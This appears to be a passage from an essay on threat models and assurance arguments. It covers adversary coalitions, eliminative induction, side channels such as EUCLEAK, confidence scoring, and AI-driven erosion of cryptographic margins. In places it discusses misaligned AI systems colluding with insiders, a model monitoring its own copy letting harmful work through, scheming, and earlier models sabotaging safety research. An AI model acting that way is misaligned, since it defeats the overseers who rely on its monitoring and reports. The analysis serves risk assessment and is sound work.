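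However, many useful protocols can't meet this standard on their own. For example, two parties can't make universally composable commitments, the digital equivalent of putting a message in a sealed envelope, unless they have some trusted starting point, such as a random string that neither of them chose. Any definition that guarantees security alongside arbitrary other protocols, even a looser one, has similar limits.

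### Working through the pairs

No comparable theorem exists for burglary tests, uplift trials or evaluations of AI models. A developer who relies on these has to look for harmful combinations directly, and can do so in five steps.

1. For each exclusion, write down the exact version of the system, the defences that were in place, and what the adversary lacked.
2. List every pair of classes, including each class paired with itself.
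3. For each pair, ask what either adversary could give the other, such as knowledge, access, money, time or a distraction, and check whether it matches something on the first list.
4. If it does, add the joint adversary as a new class, or justify leaving it out.
5. Test the final system, with all its defences in place, against every class on the extended list.

The table applies the third step to an AI developer that has considered three adversaries separately.

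| What it could supply | To a novice misuser | To a dishonest employee | To a misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice misuser | – | Someone outside to receive stolen files | Physical help and accounts outside the company |
| Dishonest employee | A copy of the model without safeguards | – | Approval of a harmful change |
| Misaligned AI system | Specialist knowledge | Technical skill and fast work | – |

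The empty cells are pairs from the same class, which also need checking. Two employees could defeat a rule that requires two people to approve each change. An AI system that monitors another copy of itself might let harmful work through. Including these same-class pairs, n classes give n(n + 1)/2 pairs, so three classes give six and RAND's five categories give fifteen.

A developer who leaves out a pair of adversaries because they are unlikely to cooperate needs evidence that cooperation is unlikely. One adversary can also help another without meaning to. A thief can steal a cleaner's key, and a misuser can benefit from safeguards that an AI system weakened for its own reasons.

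Checking pairs of classes can miss a harm that needs three participants, such as opening a three-lock safe when three people each hold one key. The developer can guard against this by testing one imaginary adversary with the capabilities of every class. If that adversary can't cause the harm, no coalition of the listed classes can. If it can, the developer should find out which capabilities it needed and whether any realistic group could combine them.

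The final test should report the worst result for any class, since an average can hide it. In *Auto-ART* (2026), ten classifiers from a public ranking of robust models scored 12.3 percentage points lower on average across several kinds of attack than on ℓ∞ attacks alone. Their worst score was 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ score.

After changing a system to stop one class, the developer needs to test it again against the others, including those it resisted before. Wang and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often weakened resistance to another. If repeating every test is too expensive, the developer can start with the classes that came closest to succeeding and those that were ruled out based on the part of the system that changed.

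## Judging what the list leaves out and how much confidence remains

Checking every pair of classes on a list cannot reveal a class that is missing from it. Ruling out the listed classes does not support the coverage premise either, just as testing the stockroom door does not rule out a thief getting in through the roof.

Readers can dispute an omission only if the designer states it or someone notices it. Evidence for the list's coverage therefore has to be about the search for further adversaries, including who did it, what methods they used, and how often similar searches have missed something important.

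### Confidence from removing doubts

In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed that scientists support a general rule by eliminating the ways it could be false, instead of collecting examples that fit it. The NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces how the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later made this idea, called eliminative induction, more exact.

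Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's experiment to show that bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch tested whether bees would return to sugar placed on blue cardboard. They might have been following a shape or a smell, so he varied those too, and each variation ruled out a different explanation. Repeating the original test a thousand times might have exposed a mistake in it, but would not have shown that the bees were ignoring the smell.

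An argument that rules out adversary classes works the same way, since each class is one way in which the system could turn out to be unsafe. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, brought the method to safety cases. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), they argue that confidence in a claim should grow as people identify specific reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and remove them. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when a burglar has already got through an identical door. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when the tester's report describes a different door. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim, as when thieves do not have to use the door.

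In a second paper, *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) examine the claim that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs with no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence and treat four as removed, including the doubt that the experts may have reviewed an old design. The two remaining doubts are that the people in the trials may not have been typical and that the conditions of use may not have been. They write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six".

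A doubt about coverage is an undercutting defeater. In the keypad example, the doubt is that the designers may have missed a design error that matters. Goodenough and colleagues concede that nobody will ever identify all defeaters, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. In practice, designers eventually decide that they have resolved enough doubts.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

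Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported as well as the ones they accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that every part of a parent's body sheds particles, which gather in the reproductive cells and shape the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, although other biologists proposed this within decades. Eliminating rivals supports the remaining theory only if the true one was on the list, and Stanford thinks the history of fundamental science gives little reason to assume that it was.

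Michael Devitt, another philosopher, replies that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of nineteenth-century biologists are weak evidence about biologists today. Finnur Dellsén adds that the absence of a rival theory becomes informative once many people have looked for one for a long time.

These replies suggest that a threat model deserves little trust if two employees wrote it in an afternoon, and more if outsiders have studied it for twenty years with a reward for finding a gap. But scientists who find a rival theory usually publish it, while an attacker who finds a new method may keep it secret. In security, therefore, a long period without a reported gap is weaker evidence of a complete list than it is in science.

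### A stopwatch outside the threat model

The standard attack models in cryptography specify which messages an attacker can submit and what replies come back, but not how long the replies take. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that these response times can reveal the secret keys of several widely used schemes, including RSA.

These schemes raise a number to a secret power. A common method goes through the secret exponent bit by bit, squaring the running result each time and, if the bit is 1, also multiplying by the original number. A 1 therefore takes longer to process than a 0, and the exact time also depends on the numbers involved.

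The attacker records the total time for many known inputs, then guesses the next bit and calculates how long the resulting step would have taken for each input. Subtracting these times from the totals makes them vary less across inputs if the guess is right, but more if it is wrong, because the subtracted times are then unrelated to what the computer did. Suppose 100 steps remain and each contributes one unit of variance. A right guess reduces the variance to 99, and a wrong one raises it to 101. With enough timings, the attacker can tell the difference, settle that bit and move on to the next.

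A side channel is information that leaks from the physical process of computing, such as its timing, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Kocher's timing attack did not refute any proof about ciphers, because the proofs concerned attackers who see only messages and did not consider attackers who also measure how long the computation takes.

Some people had thought of similar attackers long before. According to a declassified US National Security Agency history, engineers at Bell Labs noticed in 1943 that a cipher machine produced spikes on an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory, and they could read the message from those spikes. Intelligence agencies studied such leaks in secret for decades. The lack of a published timing attack on RSA in 1995 was therefore poor evidence that nobody could carry one out.

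### EUCLEAK and about eighty certifications

Chip makers and evaluators responded by adding side channels to their threat models, but *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw that remained despite this. Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, studied Infineon's secure elements, small chips meant to protect their keys even from someone holding them. One of these chips is in the YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to websites.

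The device identifies itself by signing a challenge with its private key, d. For each signature it picks a new random number, k, and produces two public numbers, r and s. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key from a single signature:

d = (k × s − h) / r

Here h is a short digest of the signed message, and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed number N. To compute s, the chip needs the inverse of k, which Infineon's software found with Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions that depends on the number being inverted. If N were 23, the algorithm would take two divisions for k = 2 and five for k = 14. The software first disguised k by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was too short to protect it. Roche held a probe over the chip, used its electromagnetic emissions to time the steps, and worked back to k.

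An attacker needs the device for only a few minutes to take the measurements, but must also open the plastic case. The equipment cost about €10,000, including a computer. Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey but is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The calculations took about a day. If the device is only a second check after a password, the attacker needs the password too.

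Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable part of the software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. According to the paper's main text, evaluators tested most of the chips at the top level for vulnerability assessment, which requires resistance to attackers with High attack potential. They tested TPMs, the chips that protect a computer's start-up, one level lower, although the paper's summary describes all the evaluations as highest-level. The published list for the oldest chip family alone contains 42 certificates, 15 of them for TPMs, so a total of about 80 across four families is plausible.

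These evaluations covered the flawed code, and they are supposed to consider an attacker who holds the chip and measures its emissions. EUCLEAK therefore differs from the 1996 failure, because this class of attacker was on the list and the evaluators wrongly ruled it out.

The evaluators' one possible defence is that the attack was too difficult to count, since a certificate covers attacks only up to a certain difficulty. Roche's project lasted two years, with long pauses. On Common Criteria's general scoring table, more than six months' work by an expert scores 25 points, which is beyond High. Chip evaluators use their own table, so this does not settle how they would score EUCLEAK. But even if the first attack was too difficult to count, publishing the method made later ones much easier. An exclusion that relies on an attack being hard to discover may fail once somebody has discovered it.

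The number of evaluations made the evidence look stronger than it was. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would miss it less than 2% of the time. More likely, many missed it for the same reason. Many examined successive versions of the same products, with seven certificates issued for one pair of chip versions, and an evaluator may be less likely to re-examine code that earlier evaluators passed.

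Certification can also leave a weakness outside its scope. *sec-certs* (2023) describes Minerva, a group of timing attacks that affected a certified smartcard. The researchers traced the card's flaw to a separately certified software library with two versions of its elliptic-curve functions, "secure" and "fast". According to the library's documents, the fast version had no protection against power analysis, another side-channel attack. Anyone relying on the card's certificate would have had to read a second product's documents to learn this.

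### Searching for missing classes

Threat models often start from known attacks, which are a biased sample because incident reports leave out attackers whom nobody caught. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) retells a wartime example of the same bias. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, but the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

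One remedy is to start from the system instead, by listing everything it takes in, gives out or depends on and asking who could observe or change each item. Such a list for a web server in 1995 would have included response time.

Another is to have two teams draw up lists separately and compare them. Suppose one team finds ten classes and the other eight, with six in common. The second team found six of the first team's ten, so a rough estimate is that it finds 60% of all classes. There would then be 8 / 0.6, or about 13, of which the teams have found 12. If they had only two classes in common, the estimate would be 40, of which they would have found 16. An overlap that small is a clear warning that classes are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method underestimates the total when both teams tend to think of the same things, and it cannot detect a class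 that neither team could imagine, so a large overlap is only mildly reassuring.

### Does a count of doubts measure confidence?

Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading a score such as 4|6 as a fraction. They say that 2|4 differs from 1|2 because two doubts remain in the first case and only one in the second. They also say that the score has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

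Graydon objects that even this use departs from Cohen's. Goodenough and colleagues kept Cohen's notation but dropped his ordering of the tests. Cohen started with the tests most likely to refute a hypothesis, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore passed the first three, and has better support than one that stopped at the third. Cohen's number ranks hypotheses by their support but doesn't show how much better supported one is than another. It can only be used to compare hypotheses of the same kind that have faced the same tests.

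Without the ordering, an argument with a higher count can have weaker support. Graydon imagines a claim about software that relies on a test report. One doubt is that the testers examined the wrong version, and another is that random memory errors in the word processor corrupted the report. Removing either doubt gives a score of 1|2, although the first is serious and the second is almost absurd.

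The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the doubts. Goodenough and colleagues discuss a program with four blocks of code and two routes through it. A single test follows one route and runs three of the blocks. That test gives 1|2 if the analyst counts routes and 3|4 if the analyst counts blocks.

Duan and colleagues, whose proposal Graydon also reviews, convert the counts into a probability distribution, so that 8 out of 10 gives more confidence than 4 out of 5. The average is 80% in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points for 8 out of 10 and about 16 for 4 out of 5. A developer could therefore raise its apparent confidence without new evidence by splitting each of its five doubts in two.

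Goodenough and colleagues addressed some of this by assuming that developers would not list trivial doubts to improve a score, and by advising readers to look at the number of doubts remaining, which shows how much work is left. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently. Graydon grants that an imperfect measure might be useful, but in 2016 nobody had published a study showing that its benefits outweighed the errors it could cause. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method still does not define how much confidence a developer gains from removing a doubt.

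The same distinction applies to adversary classes. If the classes are nested, they resemble Cohen's ordered tests, and we have more reason to trust a door that stops the first four classes of burglar than one that stops only the first three. If the classes are merely listed, excluding four out of five provides very little assurance, because the fifth may be the most likely to attack, so a reader needs to know which class remains.

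*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for raising or dismissing each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. It warns that developers can add "confidence-inflating" defeaters and manipulate numerical scores. Written reasons let a reviewer notice when a developer has removed only easy doubts, though they don't prevent either practice.

### Recording doubts and accepting some of them

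Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, uses judgment rather than a count to determine when a safety case is finished. The people who wrote the case must have examined every credible doubt and be confident that none of those remaining would change the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the smaller claims in an argument to logically guarantee the larger one. An argument that goes through hazards one at a time therefore needs an extra claim that the developer has found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. In an argument about adversaries, this claim combines the coverage premise with much of joint validity. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a developer could support the claim by showing that it diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That is good evidence of a careful search, but EUCLEAK shows that careful people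 using accepted methods can miss the same vulnerability for years.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to handle a doubt such as "there are overlooked cases". A reviewer attaches the doubt to the step it challenges. That step and every claim that depends on it then count as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt. The developer can refute the doubt with evidence, change the system to remove it, or, if it is minor enough, accept it as a residual doubt and explain why.

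Before accepting a doubt, the developer has to consider how likely they are to have misjudged it and how bad the consequences could be. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the resulting risks into four levels. A significant risk is too large to accept, so the developer must eliminate or reduce it. A minor risk is acceptable alone, but many together might not be. Ten could be fine and a hundred too many. A group of minor risks is manageable if its total stays below the acceptable limit. Risks are negligible if even a large number of them would not matter.

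YubiKey owners faced such a decision in September 2024. Yubico had replaced the vulnerable software in new devices, but owners could not update old ones. NinjaLab advised people to keep using them because the attack required physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill, and the devices protected against phishing, a much more common threat. This advice is sensible for most people, but someone targeted by a wealthy and determined attacker might decide differently, so an accepted risk should come with a statement of who bears it.

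Some doubts about coverage may never go away. Barrett and colleagues drew up a safety case for RobotCorp, the imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write its robots' software. The case included the claim that the company had identified all residual risks, but employees' behaviour might change in unforeseeable ways as they kept using the agent. Barrett and colleagues rated this doubt high and concluded that better evidence or arguments could not resolve it. They also left open why the company's target was a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, since nobody had derived that number.

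According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which reviews the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, someone must assess, communicate and accept the risk from each residual doubt. The review suggests that reviewers estimate that risk themselves before reading the developer's figure, so that the figure does not influence them.

Assurance 2.0 also offered ways to calculate confidence. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in each of four exclusions and 90% confident in coverage. Multiplying the five figures gives about 73%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (4 × 5% + 10% = 30%), which leaves a confidence of at least 70%.

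Both calculations give a higher figure when the list is shorter. If the developer deletes one class and changes nothing else, the product rises from 73% to 77%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this effect and reply that after such a deletion the remaining claims no longer guarantee the conclusion, so the developer has to repair the argument and reconsider its figures. In this example, confidence in coverage should fall sharply. But this correction depends on somebody noticing that the class is missing. A developer that never thought of the class would get the higher figure without doing anything wrong.

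In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these two methods for general use because they had developed more precise ones. They had already warned that the values meant little in absolute terms and were useful mainly for comparing arguments about the same system. Graydon and C. Michael Holloway tested 12 other proposals for calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI, quotes their conclusion that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

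### Adding up the risk

Confidence in the argument is different from the risk that remains if the argument is right. The developer estimates that risk by multiplying the number of attempts it expects from each class by the highest success rate consistent with its evidence. The table uses invented figures.

| Class | Attempts a year | Highest chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year, at most |
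|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Skilled individuals | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.010 |
| State agencies | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.010 |
| **All listed classes** | **1,111** | | **0.022** |
| An unlisted class | 0.05 | 1 in 2 | 0.025 |

The chance of at least one success cannot exceed the expected number of successes, so the listed classes pose a risk of at most 2.2% a year. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, as long as each limit still applies when attackers have learned from earlier attempts. Attackers from different classes who work together would need their own row.

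The last row represents an adversary that nobody considered, who attacks once every twenty years on average and succeeds half the time. This adversary adds more to the total than the four listed classes combined. Improving all four exclusions tenfold would reduce the total from 0.047 to about 0.027, and making them perfect would reduce it to 0.025.

Experience is unlikely to show that the figure in the last row is small. At even odds, an unlisted class matches the listed total if it attacks once every 23 years. By the rule of three for null results, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 68 years without an attack, and the defender would have to be sure of noticing one. The figure is therefore a guess, but writing it down is still useful because it shows when further testing of the listed classes is no longer worthwhile.

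A risk that is small for one operation can also become large over many. If a security level stops 98% of attempted thefts and attackers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. To keep the total risk at 2%, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 0.02%.

### Errors that affect several classes

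The 87% figure assumes that each operation succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the system has a flaw every attacker can exploit, and that otherwise no attack works. Each operation still has a 2% chance of success, and the expected number of successes in 100 operations is still two. But the chance of at least one success falls to 2%, and if one operation succeeds, all 100 do. The difference matters a great deal to a defender who could recover from two thefts but not from a hundred.

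The developer's exclusions can share errors in the same way, for example if the same team tested every class or every test relied on the same software. Suppose each of four exclusions has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one exclusion is wrong is about 19%. If instead most of the 5% comes from a shared cause that has a 4% chance of making all four wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong falls to about 8%, because the errors tend to coincide. But if the developer discovers that one exclusion is wrong, the chance that each of the others is wrong rises from 5% to about 80%.

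A developer in that position should stop relying on all four until it knows what went wrong. EUCLEAK required this kind of response. Roche first found the flaw in an old smartcard, then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey and found the same leak in two newer Infineon products. Electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets also use Infineon chips, although Roche did not test any of these passports or wallets.

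Shared errors also matter when a bound is very small. The table puts amateurs' chance of success at no more than one in a million per attempt, or about 0.1% a year if they make 1,000 attempts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for this figure is unsound, and that amateurs would then succeed one time in ten. In that case at least one of the 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed, which raises the overall chance of a success each year to about 1.1%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Reducing the bound to one in a billion would hardly help, but a second, independent argument might.

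That second argument has to be of a different kind from the first. Bloomfield and Rushby show that new evidence adds the most confidence when, given the evidence already collected, it would still be surprising if the claim were false. After many successful tests, another success is no surprise, but a mathematical analysis of the code could still find a problem. Even then, the developer cannot simply multiply together the doubts left by each argument. Goodenough and colleagues cite work by Littlewood and Wright in which two arguments gave less confidence than one alone, because the second gave reason to doubt an assumption behind the first.

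### Whether AI companies can reach high assurance

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies will manage to show that their most dangerous systems pose very little risk, meaning a total chance of existential catastrophe below about 0.25% over a company's lifetime. If a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, Greenblatt puts the chance that it can show this at less than 20%.

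One reason is that the company would probably need to protect its model against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which is RAND's top security level, and Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to achieve this in time. The other is that the model might be scheming. Even if all the evidence were favourable, which Greenblatt considers unlikely, the probability of scheming might fall only to about 3%. The company would then have to reduce the risk by a further factor of twelve. Greenblatt thinks there is a 40% chance that safeguards designed to contain a scheming model cannot achieve even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive.

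Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that they would add about six years' worth of research. Five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases of their own, since they might sabotage the work.

These are one person's estimates, and they depend on AI advancing quickly and on a strict standard. Greenblatt thinks a case for a 5% risk would be more feasible, though it would probably still need the top level of security. The published record so far is consistent with the doubt. METR accepted that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models was low, but did not accept that the company's report had ruled misalignment out.

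Those two judgements are compatible, because a system can be safe even if no one can show that it is. Greenblatt makes a similar distinction between having an 80% chance of safety, which may be fairly easy, and being very confident of safety in 80% of possible situations, which is much harder. A company that cannot make the case may be running either a small risk or a large one.

Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on without such a case, since a pause could last years and competitors would overtake them. Greenblatt is therefore less enthusiastic about tests that would support a safety case if a model passed but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it failed. Tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, or help a company choose between safeguards, would be useful even to a company that never completes its safety case.

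## Keeping the argument valid as capabilities change

A safety argument can be sound when its author finishes it and wrong a year later. Suppose the shop owner has shown that no thief with €200 worth of tools can get into the stockroom before the guard arrives. That result can stop being true in three ways.

Thieves may move up a class. If the local burglars now have €2,000 to spend, the result is still true, but it covers fewer of the people who might try to break in, and the owner has to add a class. A class may also gain a new ability. If the price of a cordless grinder falls from €250 to €150, a thief with €200 can buy one, so the owner has to repeat the tests even though the definition of the class hasn't changed. The protected system may change too. If the guard's office moves from ten minutes away to twenty, the owner has to repeat every test that relied on the guard.

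When an adversary gains an ability, either the adversary has moved up a class or the class itself has become more capable, depending on how the designer defined the classes. If the classes are based on skill, a burglar who learns to pick locks from an AI model has moved up a class. If they are based on money, the burglar is in the same class as before, and that class has gained an ability.

### Security strength in bits

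Cryptographers track such changes by measuring security in bits. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. NIST, the US standards agency, rates RSA with a 2048-bit key at 112 bits, and rates both RSA with a 3072-bit key and the AES-128 cipher at 128 bits. The longer RSA key therefore takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as the shorter one.

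This scale makes it easy to plan for faster computers. If attackers' computing power doubles every two years, they gain one bit in that time. An attacker who can manage 2^80 operations today would need 64 years to reach 2^112 and 96 years to reach 2^128.

These ratings apply only to attackers with ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with Shor's algorithm. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In 2025, Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware speed and error rate, so better methods alone reduced the required machine size twentyfold.

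The newer attack also takes longer, so it uses about the same number of qubit-hours. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. A designer who had defined quantum attackers by machine size would have had to redraw the boundary in 2025, but one who had used qubit-hours might not have.

### Data recorded today

An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the cipher is broken, so replacing the cipher later does not protect copies the attacker already has. Suppose an organisation needs m years to replace its cipher, its messages must stay secret for s years after it sends them, and a working attack is t years away. The last message sent under the old cipher is safe only if m + s ≤ t. If migration takes five years and messages must stay secret for 20, the old cipher has to hold for 25 years.

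In a June 2026 summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) noted that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data for this purpose. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that by December the US National Security Agency (NSA) was saying that adversaries were doing so.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, carry a different risk. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the old key, so it is enough to replace the key before anyone can forge signatures with it. But equipment that nobody can update may trust the old key for as long as it runs.

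The United States now has official dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order signed in June 2026 requires the most valuable and high-impact systems to use it for key exchange by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, began putting the order into effect two days later. Classified and military networks follow separate NSA rules called CNSA 2.0, which have a deadline on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

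These dates limit m but not s. If an agency switches in 2030 and sends a file just before then that must stay secret for 25 years, the old cipher has to hold until 2055.

### Weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

Hardware improves gradually, but a new method of attack can remove decades of margin at once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

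*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that breaking HAWK-512, one version of the candidate, required 2^150 operations before the attack and at most 2^108 after it. If faster computers reduced security by one bit every two years, they would have taken 84 years to produce the same 42-bit reduction.

The table lists this attack and others that AI models found in 2026.

| Scheme | What the models found | Effect on systems in use |
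|---|---|---|
| HAWK | A much faster attack on the full design | None, since it was only a candidate |
| AES-128 | A faster attack on 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling | None |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | An attack on 13 of 24 rounds that takes under an hour on a desktop computer | None |
| Serpent-128 | A practical attack on 6 of 32 rounds | None |
| SpoC | Recovery of the full 128-bit key with two queries | None, since it never became a deployed standard |
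| KINDI | An error in its security proof, and a working attack | None, for the same reason |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two current post-quantum standards | A theoretical attack by a quantum computer | No immediate threat |
| Schemes that the companies have not named | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | No immediate threat, but the schemes are in use |

Anthropic's AES attack needs 200 to 800 times less computing time than earlier ones, but it is less threatening than that sounds because the attacker must still get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. KINDI is a more serious warning for anyone who relies on proofs. Its designers had published a proof that it resisted chosen-ciphertext attacks, but a model found both a mistake in the proof and such an attack.

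*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Public-key schemes are the most exposed to such a search because they depend on a few neatly structured problems, and too few people have studied even the older ones. Ciphers such as AES are messy by design, so extra effort is less likely to break them. Years of surviving review are therefore weaker evidence for a public-key scheme than they seem.

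Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that in November Anthropic published the theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA together with three papers whose results support the security of such schemes. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the schemes, but said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They also brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't check the findings, but this expensive change of plan suggests that the companies take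 them seriously.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration immediately. Matishak and Martin report that its guidance suggests 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot move yet. A key of that length would help against a modest improvement in ordinary attacks but would do little against a quantum computer, because making the key 50% longer increases the quantum computer's work only a few times.

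The companies note that the weaknesses have always existed. If one of the new attacks breaks a scheme in fewer steps than its designer claimed any algorithm would need, that claim was false from the start. But a claim about what real attackers could do with a given budget may have been true until somebody found the attack.

The companies are keeping their methods secret, but this may not delay other attackers for long. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* describes a second, weaker attack on HAWK, which Hengyi Luo produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using a different mathematical method. The paper is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic published its own.

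### Budgets that buy more each year

Each of Anthropic's two main results in July cost about $100,000 in model use. In RAND's scheme for classifying attackers, an opportunistic professional has a budget of up to $10,000, so this kind of work was out of that attacker's reach. It may not stay there, because AI models are getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it fits within a budget is:

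Years = ln(cost / budget) / ln(r)

If the cost of a task falls 13-fold each year, a $100,000 task would come within a $10,000 budget in about 11 months (ln(10) / ln(13) years), and within an amateur's $1,000 budget in under two years. RAND's definitions would not have changed, but the classes would contain more capable attackers.

How fast the cost falls varies widely between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's example, the cost per question of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a drop of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. The table shows how long a tenfold fall takes at different rates.

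| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics test | 3.23-fold | 24 months |
| Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate | 13-fold | 11 months |
| MATH 500, another mathematics test | 24.5-fold | 9 months |
| The fastest rate in an earlier Epoch AI range | 1,000-fold | 4 months |

This calculation shows how a class defined by money changes over time, but it does not forecast attacks. A model that scores well on a benchmark may still fail to break into a real system, and an attacker also pays for things that don't get cheaper at the same rate, such as equipment, stolen passwords and accomplices. If $8,000 of the $100,000 pays for such things and their price stays the same, the attack comes within the $10,000 budget after 18 months instead of 11. If they cost more than $10,000, the attack never comes within the budget. Defenders can also use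 cheaper models to find and fix weaknesses first.

The calculation can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the attack already exists and is merely expensive. A better model may make possible an attack that nobody could previously carry out at any price. Attacks also become easier once somebody publishes the method, as with EUCLEAK, and Anthropic released working code with its HAWK paper.

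### More attempts at the same attacks

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that real attackers were making more attempts rather than inventing new techniques. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports a 24 November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

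A list of attack techniques would therefore have needed few additions, but estimates of how often attackers try would have needed revising. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, independently of the others, and an attacker has time for ten. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is just under 0.1%. If an AI agent lets the same attacker make 1,000 attempts, that chance rises to about 9.5%, although no single attempt is more likely to work. A designer who had ruled out this attacker because the chance was below a limit of 0.1% would have to withdraw the claim.

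The advice about good practice mainly reassures organisations that already follow it. Others may have escaped attack because nobody had time to try them, and attackers with agents have more time. The NCSC's findings also leave out any attacks that nobody detected.

### Margins for models that nobody has tested yet

An AI developer also changes the protected system itself, and its intended improvements often weaken the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth. But situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. The reviewers want a safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

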